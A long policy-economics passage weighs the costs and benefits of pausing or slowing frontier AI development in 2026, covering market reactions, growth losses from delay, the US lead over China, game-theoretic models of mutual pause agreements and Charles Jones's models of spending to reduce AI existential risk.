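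A fall in share prices doesn't measure lost output. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can collapse while factories and offices produce as much as before. The fall hurts mainly shareholders, and some of the lost profits are gains for other people, such as customers who pay less for computing power. Share prices can also understate a loss, because users get most of the value of a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century.

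### How markets have reacted so far

On September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown, a widely used index of chipmakers fell by almost 6% in the morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, whereas under the investor's model, large cloud companies would lose a third of their value. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that these companies could stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their spending would fall while revenue from existing data centers continued to grow. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 147 points that day, less than 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

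This is weak evidence about an enforced pause. The executives had only called for a slowdown, and Luria doubted that they would carry it out. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising that day. Still, the split between chipmakers and their customers makes sense, and it suggests that the model's estimate of the cloud companies' losses may be too high.

In November, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors evidently did not see those steps as a serious sacrifice. They may have thought them too small to matter, or hoped that a law would soon impose the same burden on Anthropic's competitors.

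### Output in the first year or two

A pause could quickly reduce output by stopping data center construction. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, as EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is roughly $400 billion a year. Because the contribution comes from the increase in investment, growth would fall by about 1.3 points if investment stopped rising, and by more if it collapsed.

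Those figures probably overstate the harm to Americans. Much of the money goes to chips made abroad, and builders, electricians and lenders would put at least some of their time and money into other projects. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), the consultancy Capital Economics thinks a retreat in AI investment could slow US growth but is unlikely to cause a recession if demand for AI services holds up. It expects economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to be affected more.

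Using AI, as opposed to building it, has so far added little to growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on evidence up to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity growth across the economy appeared small. The main economic case against a pause therefore depends on growth that the use of AI has not yet produced.

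### The lasting cost of delay

A simple model shows how much that growth could be worth. Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year without advanced AI and by 10% a year with it. If AI arrives now, consumption after t years is

C × e^(0.10t),

where C is consumption today and e^(0.10t) means continuous growth at 10%. If AI arrives a year late, consumption grows at 2% for one year and at 10% for the remaining t − 1:

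C × e^(0.02) × e^(0.10(t − 1)).

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−0.08), or 0.923. Consumption is therefore 7.7% lower than it would have been, and it stays 7.7% lower because both economies grow at the same rate from then on. (If growth is compounded once a year instead, the gap is 7.3%.) For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, 7.7% is about $4,300 a year, and the amount rises as the economy grows.

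In general, if AI adds a to the growth rate and the delay lasts D years, the loss is 1 − e^(−aD). It shrinks quickly if AI adds little:

| Growth with AI (2% without it) | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| 2.68% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 4.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 15% | 55% |
| 15% | 12% | 23% | 73% |

Economists have defended figures near the top and the bottom of this table. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on that work, but they use different assumptions. Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of less than 0.7% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion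 and Bunel's median estimate was 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much. Both papers predate most of the AI abilities that now worry Amodei, so the lowest row is probably too low.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take recent progress fully into account and still think that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, which would already make people about twice as rich in 15 years. Amodei has suggested 10% to 15%. Standard growth theory allows for such rates, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labor that normally holds growth back. But Moll and Imas argue that several things would all have to go right:

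- Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Companies would have to invest in making those things, and find buyers for them.
- AI would have to automate research.
- AI-driven cyber incidents would have to leave the gains intact.

The last condition complicates the case against a pause. If rushed development leads to the attacks Amodei fears, growth without a pause would also fall short of 10%, so the pause would cost less than the figure in the table.

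The fourth row also assumes that growth stays at 10% indefinitely. If AI instead raises growth to 10% for ten years, after which it returns to 2%, a one-year delay moves the boom from years 1 to 10 to years 2 to 11. In year 11, the delayed economy is still growing at 10% while the other has slowed to 2%, so the gap closes. People lose a good deal of income during the boom, but their grandchildren are no poorer. A delay therefore has a lasting cost only if AI raises the growth rate permanently rather than bringing a large but limited gain, and nobody knows which it will do.

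The ten-year column matters because many supporters of a slowdown think one year is too short. Larsen and Dean say their one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy. Their colleague Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. If all three are right about safety and Amodei is right about growth, the premium for a ten-year halt could exceed half of everyone's consumption for as long as the boom lasted. With 4.5% growth, it would be closer to a fifth.

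### What would continue during a pause

These figures assume that a pause stops all of AI's contribution to growth, which no pause would do. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much a halt to frontier training would reduce economic growth over one year, five years or longer. In his scenario, the best models of 2026 are freely available, and developers could still adjust them with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power it took to train them. Developers could also improve the software that connects models to tools and other programs, and run data centers more efficiently. Companies could reorganize their work around what the models already do.

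Guthmann found no good analysis of the question and gives no number. In the growth model, a one-year pause would cost 3.9% of consumption instead of 7.7% if improvements of this kind supplied half of the growth that new models would have added.

The main dispute is over robots. In one online exchange, a commenter sympathetic to slowing AI down predicted that even if AI's intelligence stopped improving in 2027, growth would exceed 5% a year as companies adapted it to robots. On that assumption, a one-year pause that prevented 10% growth would cost about 4.9%. An opponent of a pause replied that training robots also takes large amounts of computing power, so limits on chips would slow robotics too. Neither had a model to support their view. The investor's model assumes that robotics would continue almost unaffected, which partly explains why AI companies in it still earn $911 billion in the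 first year of the pause.

Slow adoption leaves a lot of room for gains from existing models. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues found, so they could go on adopting 2026 models for years. But slow adoption would also delay the cost of a pause. If companies typically take five years to make good use of a new model, a pause in 2028 would barely affect growth before the early 2030s, when they would run short of newer models to adopt. A government that looked only at growth during the pause would therefore underestimate its cost.

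### Pausing electricity in 1880

Supporters of a pause often say they favor all technology except AI. Their opponent in the exchange about robots argues that this exception will grow to cover almost all technology. If AI can replace human labor, it may eventually drive most innovation and most improvements in living standards. On this view, pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later progress would depend on it.

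This comparison is useful because it draws attention to the opportunity cost, which the comparison with smoke detectors leaves out. It is also right that the more an economy's growth depends on AI, the more a pause would slow that growth.

A pause in developing electric power in 1880 would have come before Manhattan had a power station, whereas a pause in AI development now would leave more than a billion people using powerful models. A closer comparison might be a ban on larger generators around 1900, when factories had only begun to use the ones they had. American factories took until the 1920s to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work. A ban of a year or two might have made little difference, but a twenty-year ban would have been a disaster.

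Electricity also never threatened to kill everyone. In defence of the comparison, its author replies that major technologies have always destroyed the world as some people knew it, as farming did for many hunter-gatherers, and that digital minds may matter as much as human ones. Readers who accept this will see less to lose from continuing AI development, but the reply concerns what is valuable and doesn't change how much growth a pause would cost.

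### Whether slower development could be faster

Some people who want rapid progress also favor pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) adapts a military saying to make the case: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks a slowdown would help the frontier companies themselves by giving them time to reduce "overhangs", which usually means gaps between what a technology makes possible and what people have done with it.

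A slowdown could speed up AI progress overall by avoiding a backlash. Alexander suggests that even a small AI disaster could provoke governments to overreact, as they did with aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how far a government may go after an accident on the other side of the world. If an AI accident would lead to a ten-year shutdown, a one-year slowdown reduces the total expected delay only if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 10 percentage points. It might, but that would be a large effect for a one-year slowdown, and a cheaper measure that prevented the same accident would be better.

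A related argument is that an economy can absorb new technology only so fast, because prices, jobs and skills take time to adjust. Above that speed, faster progress in AI would bring disruption without much extra benefit, so slowing it would cost little. The slow spread of AI among businesses is consistent with this. But nobody has measured the limit, and a better model can also be easier to adopt. Some benefits, such as a new drug, may also depend more on one very capable model than on thousands of businesses changing how they work.

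### Spending on resilience instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather spend money on helping society withstand AI's harms and adapt to them than on restricting AI. They call this approach *resilience*. They argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* and extended the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

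Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, while restrictions are expensive and fragile. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of inspections, diplomacy, and even military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Well-funded rivals can match a frontier AI model within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps including bans on publishing models and research. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could then undo the effort, leaving a society that had neglected its other defenses.

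Taxpayers would have to fund resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't estimate the total cost. They admit that the US government has done little of this work. But much of the spending would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless, because hospitals and power grids already face attacks by human hackers. A pause would bring much less benefit in that case.

In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, much of resilience is self-insurance, because it makes a loss smaller when it comes. This works well against cyberattacks and other disasters that leave survivors, but it helps much less against extinction, unless the defenses are strong enough to stop the attack altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that limiting who can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, and that one of their own proposals, making capable models widely available, could make a superintelligence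 harder to control. They accept that trade-off because they consider misuse by people the more serious concern.

They also reject the kind of calculation attempted here, because they think nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions. The table of delays partly supports their view, since its estimates for a one-year pause range from 0.07% to 12% of consumption. That range is too wide to show whether a pause is worth its cost, but it does show that the answer depends mainly on how much growth AI would add and how many years the pause would last.

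## What a slowdown would cost in strategic lead

Unlike a household that buys a smoke detector, a country that pauses AI development might help a rival catch up, so any lead it gives up is a downside of the pause. Months are a convenient unit for this loss because people measure both leads and pauses in them, but nobody agrees on what a month of lead is worth.

### How far ahead the United States is

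Western experts generally think the best American models are about six months ahead of China's, according to the New York Times report *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months.

The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

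Some analysts give the gap as a percentage of performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages don't convert into months. Two models can score nearly the same on an easy test and still differ a lot on harder work, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the tests have become too easy.

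America's lead over China is much larger in computing power than in AI models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander, 2025) said that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which Alexander equated with a lead of one to two years. The lead in models is shorter, presumably because Chinese developers can learn from American models and research. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between models "narrow and fragile".

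### How much lead each measure uses up

Alexander used the tenfold advantage to argue that safety laws would not harm the American position. If they add 2% to the cost of training, an American company can still train a model 10/1.02, or about 9.8, times as large as China's best, or 9.9 times if they add 1%.

His numbers also give the loss in time. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and each further doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost uses up

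log₁₀(1.02) × 12 to 24 months,

or about three to six days. If the cost were 10% instead, it would use up two to four weeks. Alexander allows that lawmakers might pass ten measures of that size, which would multiply training costs by 2.6 and use up five to ten months, so cheap rules stay cheap only if there aren't too many of them. But selling China advanced chips could do more damage than all ten. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it would cut the advantage to about twofold, which is a loss of 8 to 17 months on the same conversion.

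For waiting periods and delayed training, Lifland gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to American progress | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 2–3% |
| Six-week delay to one training run, like Anthropic's | 2 to 3 days | 1–2% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 8–15% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 33–83% |
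| Six-month halt | 6 months | 100% |

For the waiting periods, the lower figure is the delay until AI can do all AI research, and the upper figure is the delay until it can do nearly all white-collar work. The six-week delay sets Anthropic back so little because its other research continues in the meantime.

The last column is based on China continuing at its usual speed. If Chinese developers depend on American advances, a US slowdown would slow them too, and the US lead would shrink less.

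### How long a leader can stand still

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by an amount *a* each month. It also picks up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls *diffusion*, and this closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy as it gets closer, and in the end it must rely on its own research. It catches up after

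ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months,

which is longer than the original lead. In Gan's main scenario, a leader with a six-month lead can stop for 12 months before its rival draws level.

The AI Futures Project paired its estimate of the lead with a catch-up time of about a year, twice as long as the lead itself. Gan took both figures as given and calculated that, for them to be consistent, 81% of the rival's initial progress would have to come from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share. If the rival kept pace entirely through its own research, a six-month lead would last only six months, which is roughly the time that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect an American pause to gain. The available time could therefore be six months or twelve, depending on how much Chinese developers rely on American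 work.

### Pausing while computing power grows

Suppose the leader does have 12 months to use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a pause of that length would make AI development safer. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Having a capable model in the world adds some risk every month, and each step up to a stronger model also adds risk.

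To isolate the effect of growing computing power, Gan assumes at first that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then works as follows:

1. The company keeps its first model for an extra year. That model is fairly safe, so waiting adds only 0.028 to the *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks.
2. Meanwhile, the company's computing power quadruples. When work resumes, the company passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each, which saves 0.201.
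3. The company still takes all the same steps up, so the danger from those steps doesn't change.

The cumulative hazard *H* therefore falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), falls from 75% to about 70%. An early pause can reduce the risk even if nobody learns anything during it. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the company's model is already so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than the faster finish saves.

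This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. Many people who worry about pauses fear that unused computing power would let AI advance too quickly for anyone to control once the pause ended. If they are right, the faster finish could add risk.

The effect is much larger if safety research works. Gan assumes that a month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later risk. If the company moves its research computing power into safety during the pause, then returns to its original pace without using the extra chips to speed up, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15%. Gan chose the 8.3% figure, rather than measuring it, to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

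The size of the lead also limits how much safety a company can promise. Gan calculates that keeping the risk from each of three companies below about 1.6% a month would require safety research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months with every chip devoted to safety. The companies have 30 months: the 18 that development takes anyway, plus the 12 they can fall behind. If safety research were half as productive, they would need 34 months and could not keep the risk that low on any schedule without losing the lead.

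### When the rival keeps going

A pause looks less safe when there is a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% if the two countries race, and at 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety. But a domestic cap on monthly risk raises the worldwide probability to 97%, and a rule that companies must do their research with older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most toward the end, when models are most dangerous, so the rival catches up and the world has two dangerous programs instead of one.

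The result is worrying because the older-models rule resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposes. However, the lag in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is 21 months, so the result is weak evidence about a lag of 60 to 90 days.

The benefit of pausing also depends on what happens when the first country finishes. Gan assumes the first country can then stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe, perhaps by intervening. Without that assumption, the race ends in catastrophe 99% of the time and the 12-month pause only lowers this to 94%, so an American pause would use up the whole lead for very little benefit.

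### How long a mutual pause could last

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, and they can pause for longer. On the same assumption about the first country to finish, a mutual pause of one year leaves a 27% risk, two years 7%, and three years 2.3%. The difficulty is that either country could cheat, and Gan finds that cheating becomes easier as the pause goes on:

1. Both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips. A secret program that began on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. One that began after a year would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months.
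2. Gan scores the outcomes for each government: 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheat caught in time ends up in a race. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is no better than complying once *q* reaches about 32%.
3. The less time a cheat needs, the more often inspectors must be able to find violations to keep that chance at 32%. They need a rate of 0.032 findings a month when catching up takes 12 months, and 0.067 when it takes 5.7.
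4. Monitoring costs each government 27 times that rate. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between a pause and a race, so the rate can't exceed 0.056. That is enough only while a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the pause to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both of them.

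The main inputs and results of the two models are:

| | Assumed | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | 18 months at full speed; 75% risk; computing power doubles every six months; half the danger comes from having the models and half from the steps up | A pause at the start lowers risk by 4.7 points even if safety research fails; a pause after month 12.8 raises it |
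| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Six-month lead; 12 months to catch up at the start; the four scores; the cost of monitoring | 8.6 and 5.7 months to catch up after one and two years; agreement lasts until month 18.9 |

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, since the scores depend on the values placed on survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The scores also imply a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, while the rest of the scenario uses 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because joining the race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

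The shrinking catch-up time is the more reliable result, because it depends only on chips continuing to accumulate. It also means that an inspection system that is good enough at first can fail later. If inspectors took ten months to find a secret program, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

What a rival would gain by cheating successfully also matters. In Gan's scenario, a rival that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, at month 39.6. Being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss only if a temporary lead is valuable.

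### What the lead is worth

Amodei thinks a strategic lead in AI is extremely valuable. He told the ChinaTalk podcast that very powerful AI would be like adding a country of 10 million people, each a Nobel-level expert in every field. In his September essay, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he warns that Chinese projects would take the risks American companies are avoiding, and that if they succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. He would also deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

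This limits both how much lead his plan can lose and what it can achieve. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work. A six-month lead might allow one extra year if Gan's assumptions about diffusion are right, but not two. A verified global agreement would remove the limit, and Amodei supports trying for one, although he stresses that compliance would be hard to check.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the lead is too short but draws a different conclusion. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. On this view, the lead is valuable mainly because it gives the United States time to negotiate. An agreement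 would prevent most of the loss of lead, but the United States would have to give up some lead before knowing whether China would agree. Under the group's preferred plan, both countries would pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 18.9 months, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give up the lead altogether. It would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit some existing models already exceed. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that led toward superintelligence, and the ban could last for decades.

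They admit that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept the loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and see no value in being first to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Under the mutual agreement they propose, the United States would still give up its lead, but China would not gain it. The agreement would also have to extend beyond the two countries, because they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.

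Critics of a slowdown put the value of winning far higher. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or supplying the open models everyone else builds on, and thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. A mutual slowdown could protect the American position in the race to superintelligence, but it would do nothing about China's existing advantage in open models. This objection to inspections and release tests is separate from how many months of delay they cause.

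Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small lead matters much. Winning a war with AI-driven drones also takes minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers. He argues that a lead matters when it lasts beyond the next model release and gives one country a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as breaking into weapons systems. He also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous, because China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. If he is right, the United States would lose little strategic advantage by pausing for a few months, even without an agreement.

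His argument is convincing for today's AI but weaker if AI starts to improve itself quickly. On Gan's full-speed path, the first six months cover about a tenth of the distance from automated software engineering to AI that beats the top experts, and the last six months cover about seven-tenths. So a six-month lead could be nearly worthless at the beginning and decisive at the end. This is another reason to pause early, when losing a month of lead matters less.

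### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quoted the policy observer Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei is trying to slow China down while admitting he will need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

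The objection is self-interested, but the problem is real. An agreement that freezes both countries at their current positions preserves the American lead, so the United States gives up little while China has to accept second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept that permanently, and that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Before talks between the two governments in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged them to discuss pacing but said nobody should expect a treaty.

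Gan's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If each country expects to end up with half the control in a race, the agreement lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the rival has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it ends before month 3. If the United States pauses alone, chip restrictions that slow the rival's own research by a quarter extend the time the rival needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.5. Export controls could therefore make a one-sided pause slightly longer, but they could make a joint pause much shorter if they convinced Beijing that it would lose the race anyway.

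## How much risk reduction is worth in economic models

The growth and lead lost to a precaution don't measure what its protection is worth. The economist Charles Jones studies that value in two papers. In the 2025 paper, the source of the $10 million figure used so far, he asks how much to spend on making AI safer while its development continues. In the earlier one, he asks when AI is so dangerous that people should do without it. Only the earlier paper applies directly to a pause.

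### The Covid-19 benchmark

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced GDP by about 4%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

Jones is cautious about this comparison. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%. Also, 1.3 million Americans died despite the lost output. But in one respect Covid-19 is closer to a pause than to a research budget, because the country gave up output mostly by doing less.

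### Deriving the spending rule

Suppose each person has income y and spends x on reducing the risk, which leaves c = y − x to consume. The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as spending rises. People choose x to maximize

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV,

where u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much utility as it is expected to save:

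u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives spending relative to consumption. If s is the share of income spent, the result is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious numbers for all three: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption. So

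0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

An effectiveness of 0.01 is very low, since 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. Even so, the recommended spending under the rule is almost 2% of GDP, because a life is worth so many years of consumption.

The main figures did not change between the first drafts and the published chapter, but Jones's wording became a little more cautious. In a January 2025 draft he called spending at least 1.8% "likely optimal", and by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal". The published chapter also places the danger in the next "decade or two", while the drafts said a decade.

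### The larger estimates

The first research project may achieve more than the thousandth, so in the full model Jones replaces fixed effectiveness with a curve on which spending brings diminishing returns. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and at most half of it can be removed. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

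Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
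| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying the other main assumptions widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

In 33.1% of the main simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and how many years of GDP people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. If the product is below 1, the best amount is zero. In the baseline, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead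 of 1%, or if spending were a tenth as effective. The zeros therefore come from cases where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's estimate of what safety is worth. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to roughly $134,000. But at $10 million per life, a person would pay only $100,000 to remove a 1% risk completely, and this spending would remove a third of that risk.

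The model seems to understate the cost. Jones includes all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he weighs only one year of reduced consumption against the value of the rest of people's lives. If the cost included all ten years, the baseline results would apply to risks about ten times as high. The best level of spending would then be zero for the baseline risk of 1%, 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, the best level of spending would be zero in more than four-fifths of the main simulations, instead of one-third.

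The same correction reduces the rough estimate of 1.8% to 0.18% a year if the spending lasts a decade. That is still about $56 billion a year for the United States. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls $100 billion easy to justify, which looks reasonable for one year's spending. Shared among 340 million Americans, $100 billion breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk by 0.003 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.997%. On his baseline curve, it would lower risk by less than half that much. But the first $100 billion on that curve is hardly more useful than the next, whereas a neglected field may have some cheap and valuable projects that are still unfunded. I think Jones is probably right that society should spend far more than it does, but his double-digit percentages require either a much higher risk than 1% or much more effective spending.

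### Spending on safety is different from pausing

In Jones's 2025 model, AI development continues however much people spend on safety. Their income isn't delayed, and he suggests thinking of it as growing rapidly because of AI. They give up only the money spent on safety research and similar work. The model doesn't include delayed cures, a lost lead or a lasting loss of consumption from delay. A result of 8% of GDP therefore justifies heavy spending on safety only if the spending works, and it doesn't justify giving up 8% of GDP through a pause.

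The economist Joshua Gans writes in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to dramatically curtail AI's improvement. That overlooks research on alignment and better monitoring, though nobody knows how much of the risk these can remove. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, makes a milder point in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. He puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so even Jones's lower figure would mean spending about as much on safety as on AI itself.

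### How much risk faster growth can justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; journal version 2024) compares using advanced AI with not using it. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for every year people run it but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Americans value a year of life at about six years' consumption, so another year of AI brings them an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so in this example they should keep running it.

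As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost then equals the benefit. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises, which economists measure with a coefficient usually written γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 (Bernoulli's logarithmic curve), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

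With the logarithmic curve, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start under any of these curves, because another year of AI brings a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%.

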